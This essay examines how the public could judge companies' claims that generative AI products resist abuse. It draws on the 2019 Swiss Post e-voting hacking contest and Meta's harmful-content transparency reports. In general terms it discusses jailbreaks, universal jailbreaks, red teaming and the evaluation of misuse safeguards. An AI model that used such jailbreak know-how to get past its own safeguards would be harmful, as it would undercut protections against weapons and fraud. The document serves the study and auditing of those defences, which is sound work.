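# What Evidence Could Show the Public That a Generative AI Product Resists Abuse

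## What a company would have to prove, and how to weigh the proof

Generative AI products write text, make images or carry out computer tasks when asked in ordinary language. The companies that sell them forbid some uses, such as help with weapons or fraud, and tell the public that the products are hard to use for those purposes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for instance, presents two products built on the same model. Organisations have to apply to use Mythos, but anyone can use Fable because, Anthropic says, it has "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards".

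That reason matters a great deal, and almost nobody who reads it can check it. Anyone can type in a dangerous request and watch the product refuse, but a badly protected product would very likely refuse the same blunt request. Finding real weaknesses takes skill, time, and often access that only the company can grant. Everyone else has to rely on announcements, test results, prize contests, statistics, and certificates, most of which the seller produced or paid for.

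Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that developers know which safety problems came up during development and how their models did in internal tests, but leave much of this undisclosed. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether "negative findings were softened or withheld". They think outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework".

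In a 2009 lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill separated trust, which people give or withhold, from trustworthiness, which is the honesty, competence and reliability of the person or institution they are judging. In a later talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she summed this up as "trustworthiness before trust" and "Trust is the response". Pollsters can measure trust. In a British poll of 2007, 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said so of journalists. But such figures don't show who deserves trust. Professional investors trusted Bernard Madoff with billions, and some parents mistrusted the MMR vaccine and exposed their children to measles. O'Neill answered the advertiser's line that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit cannot be wrong by saying that "they jolly well can", and the same is true of a chatbot's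 many contented users.

Trustworthiness is hard to judge because the untrustworthy have to hide what they are or fail at once, a problem O'Neill thinks goes very deep. A company with weak safeguards therefore has every reason to produce the same signs as a company with strong ones. Even good evidence can be useless to a layperson, like the consent forms that patients sign without understanding them. Brundage and colleagues note that many details of AI security are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them, so publishing more documents will not by itself tell the public whom to believe. A non-expert needs evidence that is simple enough to assess and that a company with a weak product could not easily produce.

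### What stands between a request and a harmful answer

A *safeguard* is any measure that stops a product from helping with harmful requests. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a fairly full set for an imaginary developer. The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests. It also uses *classifiers*, separate AI systems that screen each request, and each answer before the user sees it, and block any they classify as dangerous. It suspends and then bans accounts that keep making harmful requests, and it checks identities so that banned users cannot return under another name. It runs a *bug bounty*, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, and retrains its systems on known flaws every 24 hours.

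A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Many jailbreaks work on one question and fail on the next. A *universal jailbreak* works across most harmful requests in some domain, such as biology, which makes it far more useful to an attacker. Tests differ in how much a jailbreak must achieve to count as universal. Clymer and colleagues use a strict definition, which requires a recipe that anyone can apply mechanically and that gets the answer an unprotected model would have given. A contest with a looser definition would record more universal jailbreaks against the same product. By the end of 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

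People find jailbreaks by *red teaming*, which means attacking a system to learn where it is weak. The attackers may be employees, contractors or members of the public. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a real attacker may put in far more effort than a red team, so the red team should get extra advantages to compensate. It adds that somebody other than a safeguard's builders should do the attacking, because builders tend to overlook its weaknesses.

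### Three claims under one slogan

A company that says its product resists abuse could mean that the product is hard to break, that people rarely abuse it in practice, or that the company finds and repairs failures quickly. Sellers often conflate these claims, but any one of them can be true while the others are false.

A product that a competent attacker could break in ten minutes may see very little abuse if few people have a reason to try. Another product may resist weeks of expert attack, but once one expert gets through and posts the method, thousands of people with no skill can abuse it. A company may also repair every reported flaw within a day while most attackers report nothing.

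Each claim needs its own evidence. The natural measure of difficulty is how much skill, time and money an attacker needs. To measure abuse in practice, somebody has to estimate the *prevalence* of rule-breaking, meaning its share of all use, including the cases the company missed at the time. A count of banned accounts does not show prevalence, since it rises both when abuse grows and when detection improves. Bengio and colleagues find that harms such as AI-assisted fraud and fake intimate images are well documented, but that systematic data on how common they are remain limited. The evidence for repair is a record of when a flaw appeared, when the company learned of it, when the fix went in, and whether the fix held.

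Clymer and colleagues show how to measure these things separately. In their main evaluation, the developer does not ban the red team's accounts, because constant bans would leave the attackers little time to look for jailbreaks. Instead, it tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their score, based on a different team's estimate of how long it takes to get round a ban. The developer assesses the speed of repair separately. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* similarly distinguishes between safeguards that stop a user from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, safeguards that keep dangerous users off it, and maintenance that keeps both working. None of them measures how much abuse takes place.

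Maintenance matters because the product on sale in autumn may differ from the one testers attacked in spring. After launch, more people try to break a model, and their methods spread. Companies also change safeguards deliberately. Constantin reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. The change did not necessarily make the model easier to abuse, because a more accurate filter can block fewer innocent questions and just as many dangerous ones. But any test done before the change was of a different filter. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

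### How much a clean result is worth

Suppose a company reports that testers attacked its product and failed. How far should that move a reader who began undecided?

It depends on how often a product that really resists abuse would get such a result, and on how often a product that does not would get it too. Statisticians call the first figure divided by the second the *likelihood ratio*. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, uses it like this:

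odds after the result = odds before the result × (chance of the result if the product is strong ÷ chance of the result if it is weak)

If 100 products are strong and 100 are weak, a reader should be 50% confident that one picked at random is strong. If 90 of the strong products and 60 of the weak ones pass an easy test, then 90 of the 150 clean results come from strong products, and hearing of a clean result should raise her confidence to 60%. If the same 200 products take a hard test, and 90 strong products but only 5 weak ones pass, then 90 of the 95 clean results come from strong products, and her confidence should rise from 50% to about 95%.

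The whole gain came from how badly the weak products did, because the strong products did equally well on both tests. The press release could have been identical for either test.

*Informative evidence* is evidence we would be much more likely to see if a product resists abuse than if it does not. *Performative evidence* is a demonstration that would look much the same either way. Calling evidence performative does not imply bad faith, since a company may sincerely believe in a test that nearly every product passes.

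The reader's starting point also matters. Someone who thinks one product in five is strong should be about 27% confident that a product is strong after it passes the easy test, and about 82% confident after it passes the hard one. More easy tests help only if they are independent. Five independent passes, each with a ratio of 1.5, would make an undecided reader about 88% confident, but five tests that all overlook the same kind of attack provide little more evidence than one.

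Selective publication can ruin even a good test. Suppose a weak product has a 5% chance of passing the hard test, and the company quietly commissions twenty independent runs and announces only one that passed. The weak product has about a 64% chance of passing at least once, and a strong product is practically certain to. The ratio of the strong product's chance to the weak one's falls from 18 to about 1.6, and the announced pass justifies about 61% confidence that the product is strong, instead of the 95% it seemed to justify.

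Readers have to estimate the chance that a weak product would have passed the same test, and seeing other products fail it helps most. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that when the research group FAR.AI ran identical attacks on four leading models, two held out and two broke at a small fraction of the cost. Resisting attacks that have just broken a rival product is much stronger evidence than resisting attacks that are not known to have broken any product.

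Economists study a related idea called *costly signals*, which are actions that a seller of good products can afford but a seller of bad ones cannot, at least not for long. A shop that accepts all returns loses little money if its goods are sound but a lot if they fall apart. A prize for breaking a product can work in the same way. If contestants have a 5% chance of breaking a strong product and a 95% chance of breaking a weak one, a $100,000 prize costs the company with the strong product $5,000 on average and the company with the weak one $95,000. Spending money is only a useful signal if it costs the company with the weak product more. An advertising campaign fails this test because it costs both companies the same, and so does a prize that nobody could win under the rules, because it costs both of them nothing.

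### When nobody gets through

The most common clean result is that no one has broken the product. Surgeons had to interpret the same kind of result long before AI companies did, when they reported series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) reminded them of the *rule of three*, which it credits to the statistician Hanley. If an event has not happened in *n* cases, and *n* is above 30 or so, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/*n*.

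If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. At any higher success rate, *n* attempts would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time.

A run of 300 failed attacks is compatible with a success rate of 1%, and a run of 3,000 with a rate of 0.1%. Even the lower rate matters when many people use a product, because a million attempts would bring a thousand successes.

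The bound also leaves out everything known before the trial began. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should openly include that knowledge in the calculation, and that "it is better to be candid than conservative". For AI safeguards, the relevant knowledge is the long record of systems that broke once skilled people attacked them, and a short trial with no successful attacks should not outweigh that record.

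A worse problem is that the rule assumes attempts are like coin tosses. O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a business statistics textbook, gives the condition as independent events with a constant probability. Skilled attackers' attempts meet neither requirement. Attackers learn from each failure, so the hundredth attempt may have a much better chance than the first. If one person tries a thousand variations on a single bad idea, that is closer to one attempt than to a thousand. The people who enter a company's test are also not a random sample of those who will attack the product later, some of whom will be more patient or better paid.

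Above all, a successful attack can be copied. When an attacker finds a universal jailbreak and posts it, the success rate for everyone who reads the post may jump from almost zero to almost 100%, and stay there until the company repairs the flaw. By contrast, a surgeon who cuts a duct by mistake doesn't put the next patient in more danger. For a product like this, whether a reusable method exists and how hard it is to find often matter more than the average success rate per attempt.

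Clymer and colleagues therefore measure effort. Each member of their red team produces a curve that plots time spent against the number of harmful requests fulfilled, and the developer extends the curves to estimate how much effort a real attacker would need. Considering effort also helps in interpreting a clean result. If the testers are more skilled than the attackers the company is worried about, and have as much time and as much to gain, their failure is evidence that those attackers would fail too, and the result deserves more weight than the rule of three implies. A weak or hurried team's failure doesn't support that inference. Bengio and colleagues write that the absence of identified risks "does not imply that those risks are low", since red teams with little access or few resources often miss flaws.

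### Five questions

A reader cannot calculate the likelihood ratio of a press release, but she can roughly estimate it by asking who set the test, who could take part, who graded it, who could publish the results, and what a failure would have looked like. Each answer helps her judge how likely it is that a weak product would have appeared strong.

Whoever sets the test chooses the target, the time limit and the forbidden questions. A company can pick a domain where its defences are strongest, such as biology, and the result may then be accurate for that domain but useless for judging its defences against fraud. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures instead of confirming the ones a company has selected. They note that developers can currently strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use non-public information.

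Who could take part in a test matters because the result only shows that the safeguard withstood the people who attacked it. Bengio and colleagues note that a red team's findings can depend on its membership, its instructions and the number of rounds it gets, among other things. Twenty invited specialists with a month to work may test a safeguard harder than ten thousand curious visitors, but an open contest can bring in a method that no specialist had thought of. A large number of participants is little evidence unless readers also know who they were and what they stood to gain.

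Grading gets less attention than it should. Clymer and colleagues score an AI model's answer to a harmful request on a continuous scale, from useless to as good as an unprotected model would have given. Somebody has to decide where on that scale a break begins. If only a complete answer to every question counts, an attacker who gets most of the way on most questions is recorded as having failed, and the company can accurately announce that nobody succeeded even if the model leaked a good deal of harmful information.

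A company can make a weak product look strong by hiding test runs, like the twenty above, or by having testers sign a *non-disclosure agreement*, a contract that bars them from publishing findings without the company's consent. Such a contract can have a legitimate purpose, because publishing a working jailbreak endangers others. But if the company can also suppress the fact that a tester broke the product's safeguards, readers could see no reports of failure whether the product was strong or weak.

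A reader with time for only one question should ask the last. The AI Security Institute's *Principles* in effect begin with it, recommending that the developer state what its safeguards have to prevent, and preferably which attackers it has in mind and what it is assuming, before anyone gathers evidence. The evidence can then show that the safeguards failed. Without such a statement, the company can call a break "out of scope", a partial answer harmless, or a surge in bans a sign of vigilance, and so count any result as success. If no possible result would have embarrassed the company, a weak product would have passed about as easily as a strong one, and a reader who began by thinking the two equally likely should still think so.

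## The Swiss Post hacking contest of 2019

Most people who read a clean test result never find out whether the product was really strong, but in one case from voting technology they did. Early in 2019 Swiss Post, the publicly owned postal company, invited anyone to attack its new online voting system, and nobody got in. During the same weeks, researchers who read the system's code found that its main protection against undetected fraud did not work.

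Swiss cantons had been trying out online voting since 2004, under federal rules that limited how many people could use it. To offer it to all their voters, they needed a certified system whose source code was public. The federal ordinance, quoted by Haines, Lewis and colleagues in *How not to prove your election outcome*, entitled anyone to examine the code and "to write and publish studies thereon". In 2017 the federal government and the cantons added a public intrusion test, a contest in which anyone could try to break into the system. Swiss Post released the code on 7 February 2019 and ran the contest from 25 February to 24 March.

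### Four weeks of attacks

Swiss Post promised between 100 and 50,000 francs for each useful report, up to 150,000 francs in total. According to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Vote électronique* (2019), the official final report, a security firm called SCRT registered the contestants and assessed their reports alongside Swiss Post, and a committee of federal and cantonal officials supervised. The three never disagreed about a report. From public funds, SCRT received 100,000 francs and Swiss Post received 150,000 towards the contest.

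The rules confined attackers to Swiss Post's own voting infrastructure. They could not attack the cantons' computers, the printers of the voting papers or voters' own devices, and they could not flood the servers with traffic or trick people with fake messages. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Öffentlicher Intrusionstest* (2019), a factsheet for the opening day, gave reasons for these exclusions, for example that attacking a stranger's laptop is illegal and that employees who know about a test will be unusually wary of fake messages. These reasons are sensible, but a real attacker would ignore the rules. Swiss Post also made the attackers' job easier by switching off a tool that blocks suspicious internet addresses.

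Nobody broke in, altered a vote or discovered how anyone had voted. Contestants filed 173 reports, and the organisers confirmed 16, all at the lowest severity level, "best practice". Swiss Post paid 2,000 francs in total.

Swiss Post announced in *Ballot box not hacked, errors in the source code* (2019) that "around 3,200 international IT experts inflicted targeted attacks" on the system. According to the Chancellery, 3,186 participants registered, but only 1,090 people or teams logged in, 822 people collected the dummy voting papers, and 80 reported anything. The Chancellery also assumed that some participants were interested citizens, not experts. None of these figures shows how many hours anyone spent on the attack.

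### What the code readers found

With paper ballots, people who distrust a result can ask for a recount. Online votes arrive encrypted, and the system has to separate them from the voters' identities before anyone decrypts them. Several servers therefore take turns shuffling and re-encrypting the votes. A dishonest server could replace some votes during the shuffle, and nobody would see the change because the votes are still encrypted. So each server has to prove mathematically that it output the same votes it received, without revealing how it reordered them.

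*Universal verifiability* means that anyone can check these proofs to confirm that the system counted the votes it received, without trusting the people who run it. Swiss law required a somewhat weaker version, which could rely on at least one server-side component being honest.

On 12 March, halfway through the contest, Lewis, Pereira and Teague (2019) showed in *Ceci n'est pas une preuve* that whoever controlled a shuffling server could alter votes and still produce a proof that passed all the auditors' checks. They attached examples so that others could confirm it. They saw no sign of sabotage, and thought the flaw was consistent with well-meaning programmers not fully understanding some difficult cryptography. Thomas Haines and Rolf Haenni independently found the same flaw.

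By the end of the month, Lewis, Pereira and Teague had disclosed two further serious flaws. One allowed a cheating authority to turn valid votes into nonsense without the proofs revealing it. The other affected *individual verifiability*, which lets each voter use codes she receives on paper to check that the system recorded the vote she meant to cast. A corrupted voting page could submit a nonsense vote and still show her the right codes. An older version of the system, which four cantons had been using since 2016, also had this flaw.

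Lewis and her two colleagues did not enroll in the contest or work under its terms. Swiss Post offered the code under a non-disclosure agreement, which barred people from publishing a flaw until 45 days after their last communication with the code's owners about it. The three instead downloaded a copy that was circulating online, and researchers with official access confirmed that it was genuine. Lewis told PortSwigger, a security company with its own news site, that signing the agreement "would be unethical" because the public had a right to know about critical flaws in its voting system. They took no reward, but they contacted and agreed with the Chancellery and Swiss Post on when to publish.

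According to the Chancellery's final report, researchers outside the contest found all three flaws, and their findings fell outside the contest's scope because nobody had demonstrated them by attacking the test system. News reports nonetheless often credited the contest with finding the flaws. Swissinfo's *Hackers uncover ‘significant’ flaw in Swiss Post e-voting* described the first flaw as a product of the intrusion test, and a Swiss Post spokesperson told PortSwigger that finding flaws was "the very point" of the test.

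### The insider defence

Swiss Post replied in *Error in the source code discovered and rectified* that the first flaw alone did not let anyone break into the system, because an attacker would also have needed control of the company's secured infrastructure and help from several insiders with specialist knowledge.

The flaw gave an outsider no way in, as Swiss Post said, but universal verifiability is meant to protect the count from insiders and from anyone who has taken over their machines. One of the two attacks that Lewis and colleagues described required control of only the last server in the chain, provided that officials had set up the election in a particular, quite plausible way. The Chancellery concluded that the system did not meet the legal requirements. Swissinfo's *Additional flaw found in Swiss Post e-voting system* quotes the Chancellery's spokesman, who accepted that the "heart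 of the system" had not worked.

Swiss Post also admitted that the flaw had been known since 2017, and that Scytl, the Barcelona company responsible for the code, had not fully corrected it. The system had still passed certification. Researchers at the Bern University of Applied Sciences argued in SocietyByte's *Vulnerabilities discovered in Swiss Post’s e-voting system* that the problems were already visible in the specification the programmers worked from.

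Within days of the contest's end, Swiss Post withdrew the system from the votes of 19 May. It ruled out past manipulation, reasoning that the flaw in the older version would have produced invalid votes, which would have been detected at decryption. In July it abandoned the system altogether.

### Why the two tests disagreed

The contest tested whether an outsider could break in within four weeks, while the code readers looked for ways that someone already inside could cheat without getting caught. A contestant who noticed the flaw in the shuffle could not have used it against the test system without first taking over a server, so the contest was almost bound to miss it. The public could therefore learn almost nothing about such flaws from the clean result. It was better evidence that the servers could keep out casual and moderately determined intruders, which is a real but much smaller achievement.

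The contest's scope doesn't fully explain what the contestants missed. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Public intrusion test Swiss Post system 2019* mentions a planned payment for breaking individual verifiability, by casting one vote while showing the voter another. The contestants also missed the third flaw, which undermined that same protection, although by spoiling votes rather than reversing them.

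Time and access probably played a part. When the contest closed, people had had the code for 45 days, and critics called it hard to read and badly documented. Finding this kind of flaw takes a cryptographer, and the contest's terms were unattractive to cryptographers because many of them build their careers by publishing, which the agreement restricted. A researcher who last wrote to Swiss Post on 12 March could not have published before 26 April, and any further exchange of emails would have restarted the waiting period. Unless Swiss Post had announced the flaw itself, the public would have heard that nobody had hacked the ballot box and learned only a month later that the proofs were worthless.

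Haines and colleagues credit the ordinance for the discovery. They also found one of the weaknesses in a system used for a state election in New South Wales, and point out that many other countries buy from the same supplier without publishing their code. Switzerland looked worse than those countries partly because its law let people examine the code.

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier had predicted most of this two decades earlier. *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (Schneier, 1998) gives three reasons why an unclaimed prize proves little. Sponsors set arbitrary rules about what attackers may know and what counts as a break. Nobody controls the analysis, so ten people working 100 hours each may all have tried the same thing. And prizes rarely attract the best people, who can earn a fee or publish a paper with less risk of ending up with nothing. Schneier cited FEAL, a 1980s cipher whose designers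 offered a prize that nobody won, although cryptographers later broke the cipher repeatedly. He also wrote that if he offered $10,000 to anyone who could steal a book from his house and nobody did, the house might still not be secure, because perhaps no competent burglar had heard of the offer, or one had decided to wait until there was something better to steal.

Some of Schneier's complaints don't fit the Swiss contest well. The organisers published the design and the code, unlike most of the sponsors he criticised. At his rate of $125 an hour, and ignoring exchange rates and inflation, the top reward would have paid for 400 hours of expert work, though only for someone who won it. Schneier also allowed exceptions, and his own team was offering $10,000 for the best criticism of its cipher Twofish, without defining what a winning attack had to achieve. Lewis, Pereira and Teague could have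 won a prize like that, but their work did not count as an entry under the Swiss rules.

The Swiss authorities acknowledged in a factsheet on the contest's first day that such a test cannot prove online voting secure. The Chancellery also answered "No" to the question of whether the contest aimed to prove that nobody could hack the system. Its final report called the flaws in the source code the most valuable findings.

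### Later tests

The government rewrote the rules in 2022. In *Partial revision of the Ordinance on Political Rights* (2022), the Swiss Federal Chancellery acknowledged that earlier examinations and certifications had missed significant flaws that came to light once the code was public. The Chancellery now commissions most of the examinations itself; previously, the cantons or the system's operator did. A bug bounty also became compulsory. The *Federal Chancellery Ordinance of 25 May 2022 on Electronic Voting* (2022) requires the code to be online, free and without registration, and allows anyone to publish the flaws they find. A researcher who felt as Lewis did in 2019 would therefore no longer need an unofficial copy. The owner may still ask researchers to wait before publishing, but can take legal action only against someone who uses the code commercially or puts it into operation.

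Swiss Post's *Publications and source code* records that the company began publishing a new system in 2021 and opened a bounty with no end date. Swiss Post has also held a public intrusion test every summer since 2022. Its *The key facts about the 2024 e-voting hacker test* (2024) lists a top reward of 250,000 francs for manipulating the ballot without detection. Contestants submitted four reports that year, and the company confirmed one, of low severity.

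In the latest test, from 6 to 24 July 2026, Swiss Post received 85 reports, confirmed six and paid out about 38,000 francs. The most serious flaw, rated "high", could have made the voting server unavailable but could not have changed votes. Twenty selected testers could examine the system in more depth than everyone else. *Hacker test passed*, the company's announcement (Dauner, 2026), stresses that participation rose sharply, from 2,600 internet addresses in 2025 to 5,479. But the 2024 test drew 6,923 addresses and only four reports, so the number of addresses is evidently a very poor measure of how hard anyone tried.

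On their own, the recent contests deserve only a little more weight than the one in 2019. The rewards are larger and some testers see more of the system, but a few weeks of attacks from outside still cannot show whether an insider could cheat unnoticed. The years of open code are better evidence, because cryptographers can now study the system for as long as they like and publish what they find.

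Researchers outside Swiss Post have found flaws in its new system. Reversemode (2024), an independent researcher's blog, describes three that were reported through the standing bounty. One concerned the numbers that an election's encryption depends on. Under the specification, people were supposed to be able to verify how the system had generated these numbers, but the verification software never checked this. Haines and colleagues had criticised the old system for a closely related weakness. Swiss Post had already held two summer tests of the new system when the blog appeared. In April 2026, three months before the summer contest, Orange Cyberdefense, a security firm working for the Chancellery with full access to the code, reported another vulnerability.

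Each of these reports counts against a particular version of the software, but together they are the best reason to trust the system more than in 2019, because people who find serious flaws can now publish them and get paid. The federal government is still cautious. It classes online voting as a trial and has licensed it in four cantons until June 2027. The 2022 rules cap it at 30% of a canton's electorate, not counting Swiss citizens abroad and some disabled voters.

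## Meta's reports on harmful content

The Swiss contest tested how hard it was to break into a system. A company can also claim that people rarely abuse its product in practice. Social media companies were publishing figures to support that claim years before chatbots became popular, in periodic accounts of rule-breaking and enforcement called *transparency reports*. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, issued its first Community Standards Enforcement Report in May 2018, covering six kinds of forbidden content. By the last quarter of 2021, it was reporting on 14 kinds on Facebook and 12 on Instagram, and an accounting firm examined that quarter's figures.

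American states nevertheless accused Meta in court of misleading the public with these reports. In August 2026, a judge ruled that the reports did not adequately disclose the risks to young users.

### What Meta counts

Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting* defines five figures. *Content actioned* is the number of pieces of content that Meta removed, covered with a warning or otherwise acted on. Meta counts a removed Facebook post with four photos as five pieces of content, but counts the same post on Instagram as one. The figure excludes content that Meta blocks before it appears.

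The *proactive rate* is the share of the content Meta acted on that it found before any user reported it. *Appealed content* is the number of pieces that Meta reviewed again at a user's request, and *restored content* is the number it put back, whether or not a user appealed.

These four figures all start from content that Meta acted on. Only prevalence includes content that Meta missed. To estimate it, Meta samples views rather than posts. At least two reviewers check each sampled item against the rules, and a third settles any disagreement. Meta then divides the estimated number of views of rule-breaking content by the estimated number of all views. Each post therefore counts in proportion to its views, which is sensible if the aim is to measure exposure. The samples come from the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90% of views, and they don't cover every language.

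For very rare violations, Meta publishes only an upper limit, such as "at most 0.05%". A small sample can't give a more precise figure. If reviewers checked 6,000 random views and found no violations, they could be fairly confident, by the rule of three, that the true rate was below 0.05%, but they would not know how far below.

These are some of Meta's figures for Facebook in the last quarter of 2021:

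| Kind of content | Prevalence | Pieces actioned | Proactive rate | Appealed | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.02–0.03% | 17.4 million | 95.9% | 769,800 | 293,000 |
| Bullying and harassment | 0.11–0.12% | 8.2 million | 58.8% | 799,400 | 363,900 |
| Suicide and self-injury | at most 0.05% | 6.1 million | 98.8% | 200 | 95,300 |
| Child sexual exploitation | not published | 19.8 million | 99.0% | 800 | 180,500 |

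Appeals are a poor guide to mistakes, since Meta restored several hundred times as many self-injury posts as users appealed. Meta warns against using them that way, and it offers no appeal for some of the gravest violations. The gap in the bottom row is bigger, because a parent could learn that Meta acted on nearly 20 million pieces of content that sexually exploited children, and that it found 99% of those itself, but not how much of this material people saw.

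### How to score 97% and miss almost everything

Suppose people post 1,000 hateful messages on a platform. The platform removes 40 of them, including 39 that it found before anyone complained. Its proactive rate is 39 out of 40, or 97.5%, while 960 messages, or 96%, stay up.

A rival platform with the same 1,000 messages removes 900, of which it found 600 itself and users reported the other 300. Its proactive rate is only 67%, but it leaves up just 100 messages. Anyone who compared the two by proactive rate would choose the platform that leaves more messages up.

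The first platform could even reach 100% by abolishing its report button. It would then miss the one message that a user reported and remove only the 39 it found itself. Meta's attribution rule also tends to raise the rate. If a user reports a Facebook page and Meta's reviewers then find a hateful post on it, Meta counts the post as one it found proactively, unless somebody had reported the post itself.

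The proactive rate measures the share of detected violations that Meta found itself rather than through user reports. Meta calls it "an indicator of how effectively we detected violations", but a platform that misses nearly all violations can score as well as one that misses almost none. The rate alone therefore gives a reader almost no reason to prefer one platform to the other.

Some of Facebook's own staff believed their platform was not far from the invented one that leaves up 96%. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager there, gave many internal documents to American regulators and the press. In one of them, employees estimated that the company might be acting on as little as 3% to 5% of hate speech, and on about 0.6% of content that broke its rules on violence and incitement. For the last quarter of that year, Meta reported proactive rates of 95.9% and 96.6% for these categories.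 If the 0.6% estimate was right, Facebook acted on about six of every 1,000 posts that broke the violence and incitement rules, and the 96.6% rate meant that it had found nearly all of those six itself.

Those were rough staff estimates, and Facebook replied that removals were the wrong thing to count. It pointed instead to prevalence, the share of views that go to hate speech, which it said had fallen by almost half over three quarters. The reply is reasonable, because a company can reduce harm by pushing a post so far down people's feeds that hardly anyone sees it, and a count of removals would miss this. But the same reasoning is a good argument for dropping the proactive rate, which Meta continued to publish.

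Even Meta's critics misunderstand the figure. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (2024), a campaign group, wrote that Meta's technology had removed 99% of child exploitation content and 95% of hate speech "before users reported it". Most people would take this to mean 95% of all the hate speech on the platform. *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections* (Schuettler, 2026) paraphrased Facebook as arguing at a trial that it removes 99% of content that breaks its standards. None of Meta's five figures measures the share of violating content that it removes. The 99% may have come from the proactive rates, several of which are close to that number.

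### One view in 2,000, one user in 15

Prevalence is a much better measure. People disagree about whether an average across billions of views is useful to someone who wants to know what she or her child is likely to see.

In 2023, 33 states sued Meta over harm to young people. The states compared two figures for self-harm content on Instagram in 2021. Meta publicly reported that such content made up no more than 0.05% of views, or one in 2,000. In an internal Meta survey, 6.7% of users, or one in 15, said they had seen it in the past seven days.

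The second figure looks more than a hundred times worse, but they measure different things and both can be true. If each view has a probability *p* of showing self-harm content, then someone who sees *n* items has this chance of meeting it at least once:

chance of at least one encounter = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 0.0005, the chance reaches 6.7% after about 139 views. That is about 20 views a day for a week, which is not much scrolling.

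The calculation treats Meta's upper limit as the true rate and assumes that every user has the same number of views and the same risk on each one. It also assumes that people notice and remember what they saw, and that they would classify it as Meta's reviewers do. Some of these assumptions are certainly false. Someone who saw 1,000 items a week at the same rate would have a 39% chance of encountering at least one harmful item that week, far more than the survey found. If typical users saw that many items, either the true prevalence was well below the limit, people overlooked or forgot a lot, or views of harmful content were concentrated among a minority of users.

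The most worrying explanation would be that the harmful content is concentrated among a few users. At 1,000 views each a week and a prevalence of 0.05%, the average user sees self-harm content once every two weeks. If 6.7% of users received all of it, they would each see seven or eight such items a week, and everybody else would see none. Meta would publish the same prevalence in both cases. An app that chooses posts based on what each person has already looked at may well produce something like the second pattern, and the users who see the self-harm content could be the ones in most danger.

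Meta objects that a survey records users' own judgement of what they saw, which may not match Meta's rules. The difference matters a good deal for self-harm because Meta allows people to discuss suicide and self-injury to raise awareness or look for support, according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*. A user who saw such a post could easily have answered yes.

The states made the same comparison for hate speech. According to Social Media Today, a trade news site, they said Meta reported 10 or 11 views of hate speech in every 10,000, while 19.3% of surveyed Instagram users and 17.6% of Facebook users said they had witnessed "hate speech or discrimination". About 200 views per person would be enough to make these figures consistent, and the survey's wording was broader than Meta's rule. Meta said the complaint relied on "selective quotes and cherry-picked documents".

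The gap between the figures is therefore weak evidence that Meta falsified anything. The states' better argument was that Meta had both kinds of figure and included only the reassuring kind in its enforcement reports. Meta's rules are also not a neutral standard of harm, since a post can comply with all of them and still distress a teenager. If Meta had printed the survey result beside the prevalence estimate and explained how the definitions differed, a parent could have understood both.

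Four of the states took Meta to trial in August 2026, but it settled with 52 attorneys general less than ten days later, so no jury ruled on the comparison. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) report in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and change its apps for teenagers, while denying the allegations and admitting no wrongdoing.

### What the accountants checked

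The accounting firm EY examined Meta's figures for the last quarter of 2021 and concluded in May 2022 that Meta had suitable controls over how it prepared the report. EY also found that Meta had calculated the figures according to its own stated criteria, with no material misstatement. This makes it unlikely that Meta invented the numbers or badly miscalculated them.

But Meta had written the criteria. EY expressed no opinion on Meta's rules, or on whether Meta had identified and labelled rule-breaking content correctly, even though prevalence depends on how reviewers label the sampled views. EY also cautioned that different acceptable techniques "can result in materially different measurements". Its job did not include judging whether the proactive rate is a sensible measure of detection, or whether a parent could work out a child's risk from the prevalence figure.

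The platform that left up 960 of 1,000 hateful messages could have passed the same examination. Its records would show 40 removals, 39 of them proactive, and an accountant would correctly confirm the proactive rate of 97.5%. A clean opinion is good evidence that a platform keeps careful records, but a platform can do that and still be badly protected.

### The New Mexico verdict

New Mexico sued Meta separately in 2023 over the sexual exploitation of children and the addictive design of its apps. Meta's enforcement reports were part of the case from early on. According to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks regulation, the state alleged that Meta relied on a flawed prevalence metric that "materially underreported harmful content".

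On 24 March 2026, after a trial of nearly seven weeks, a jury found that Meta had wilfully broken the state's consumer protection law. MLex, a legal news service, reports that the jurors counted 37,500 violations for unfair or deceptive practices and reached a similar finding on unconscionable practices, which doubled the fine. The 75,000 violations, at the maximum of $5,000 each, came to $375 million. The state had asked for roughly $2.1 billion.

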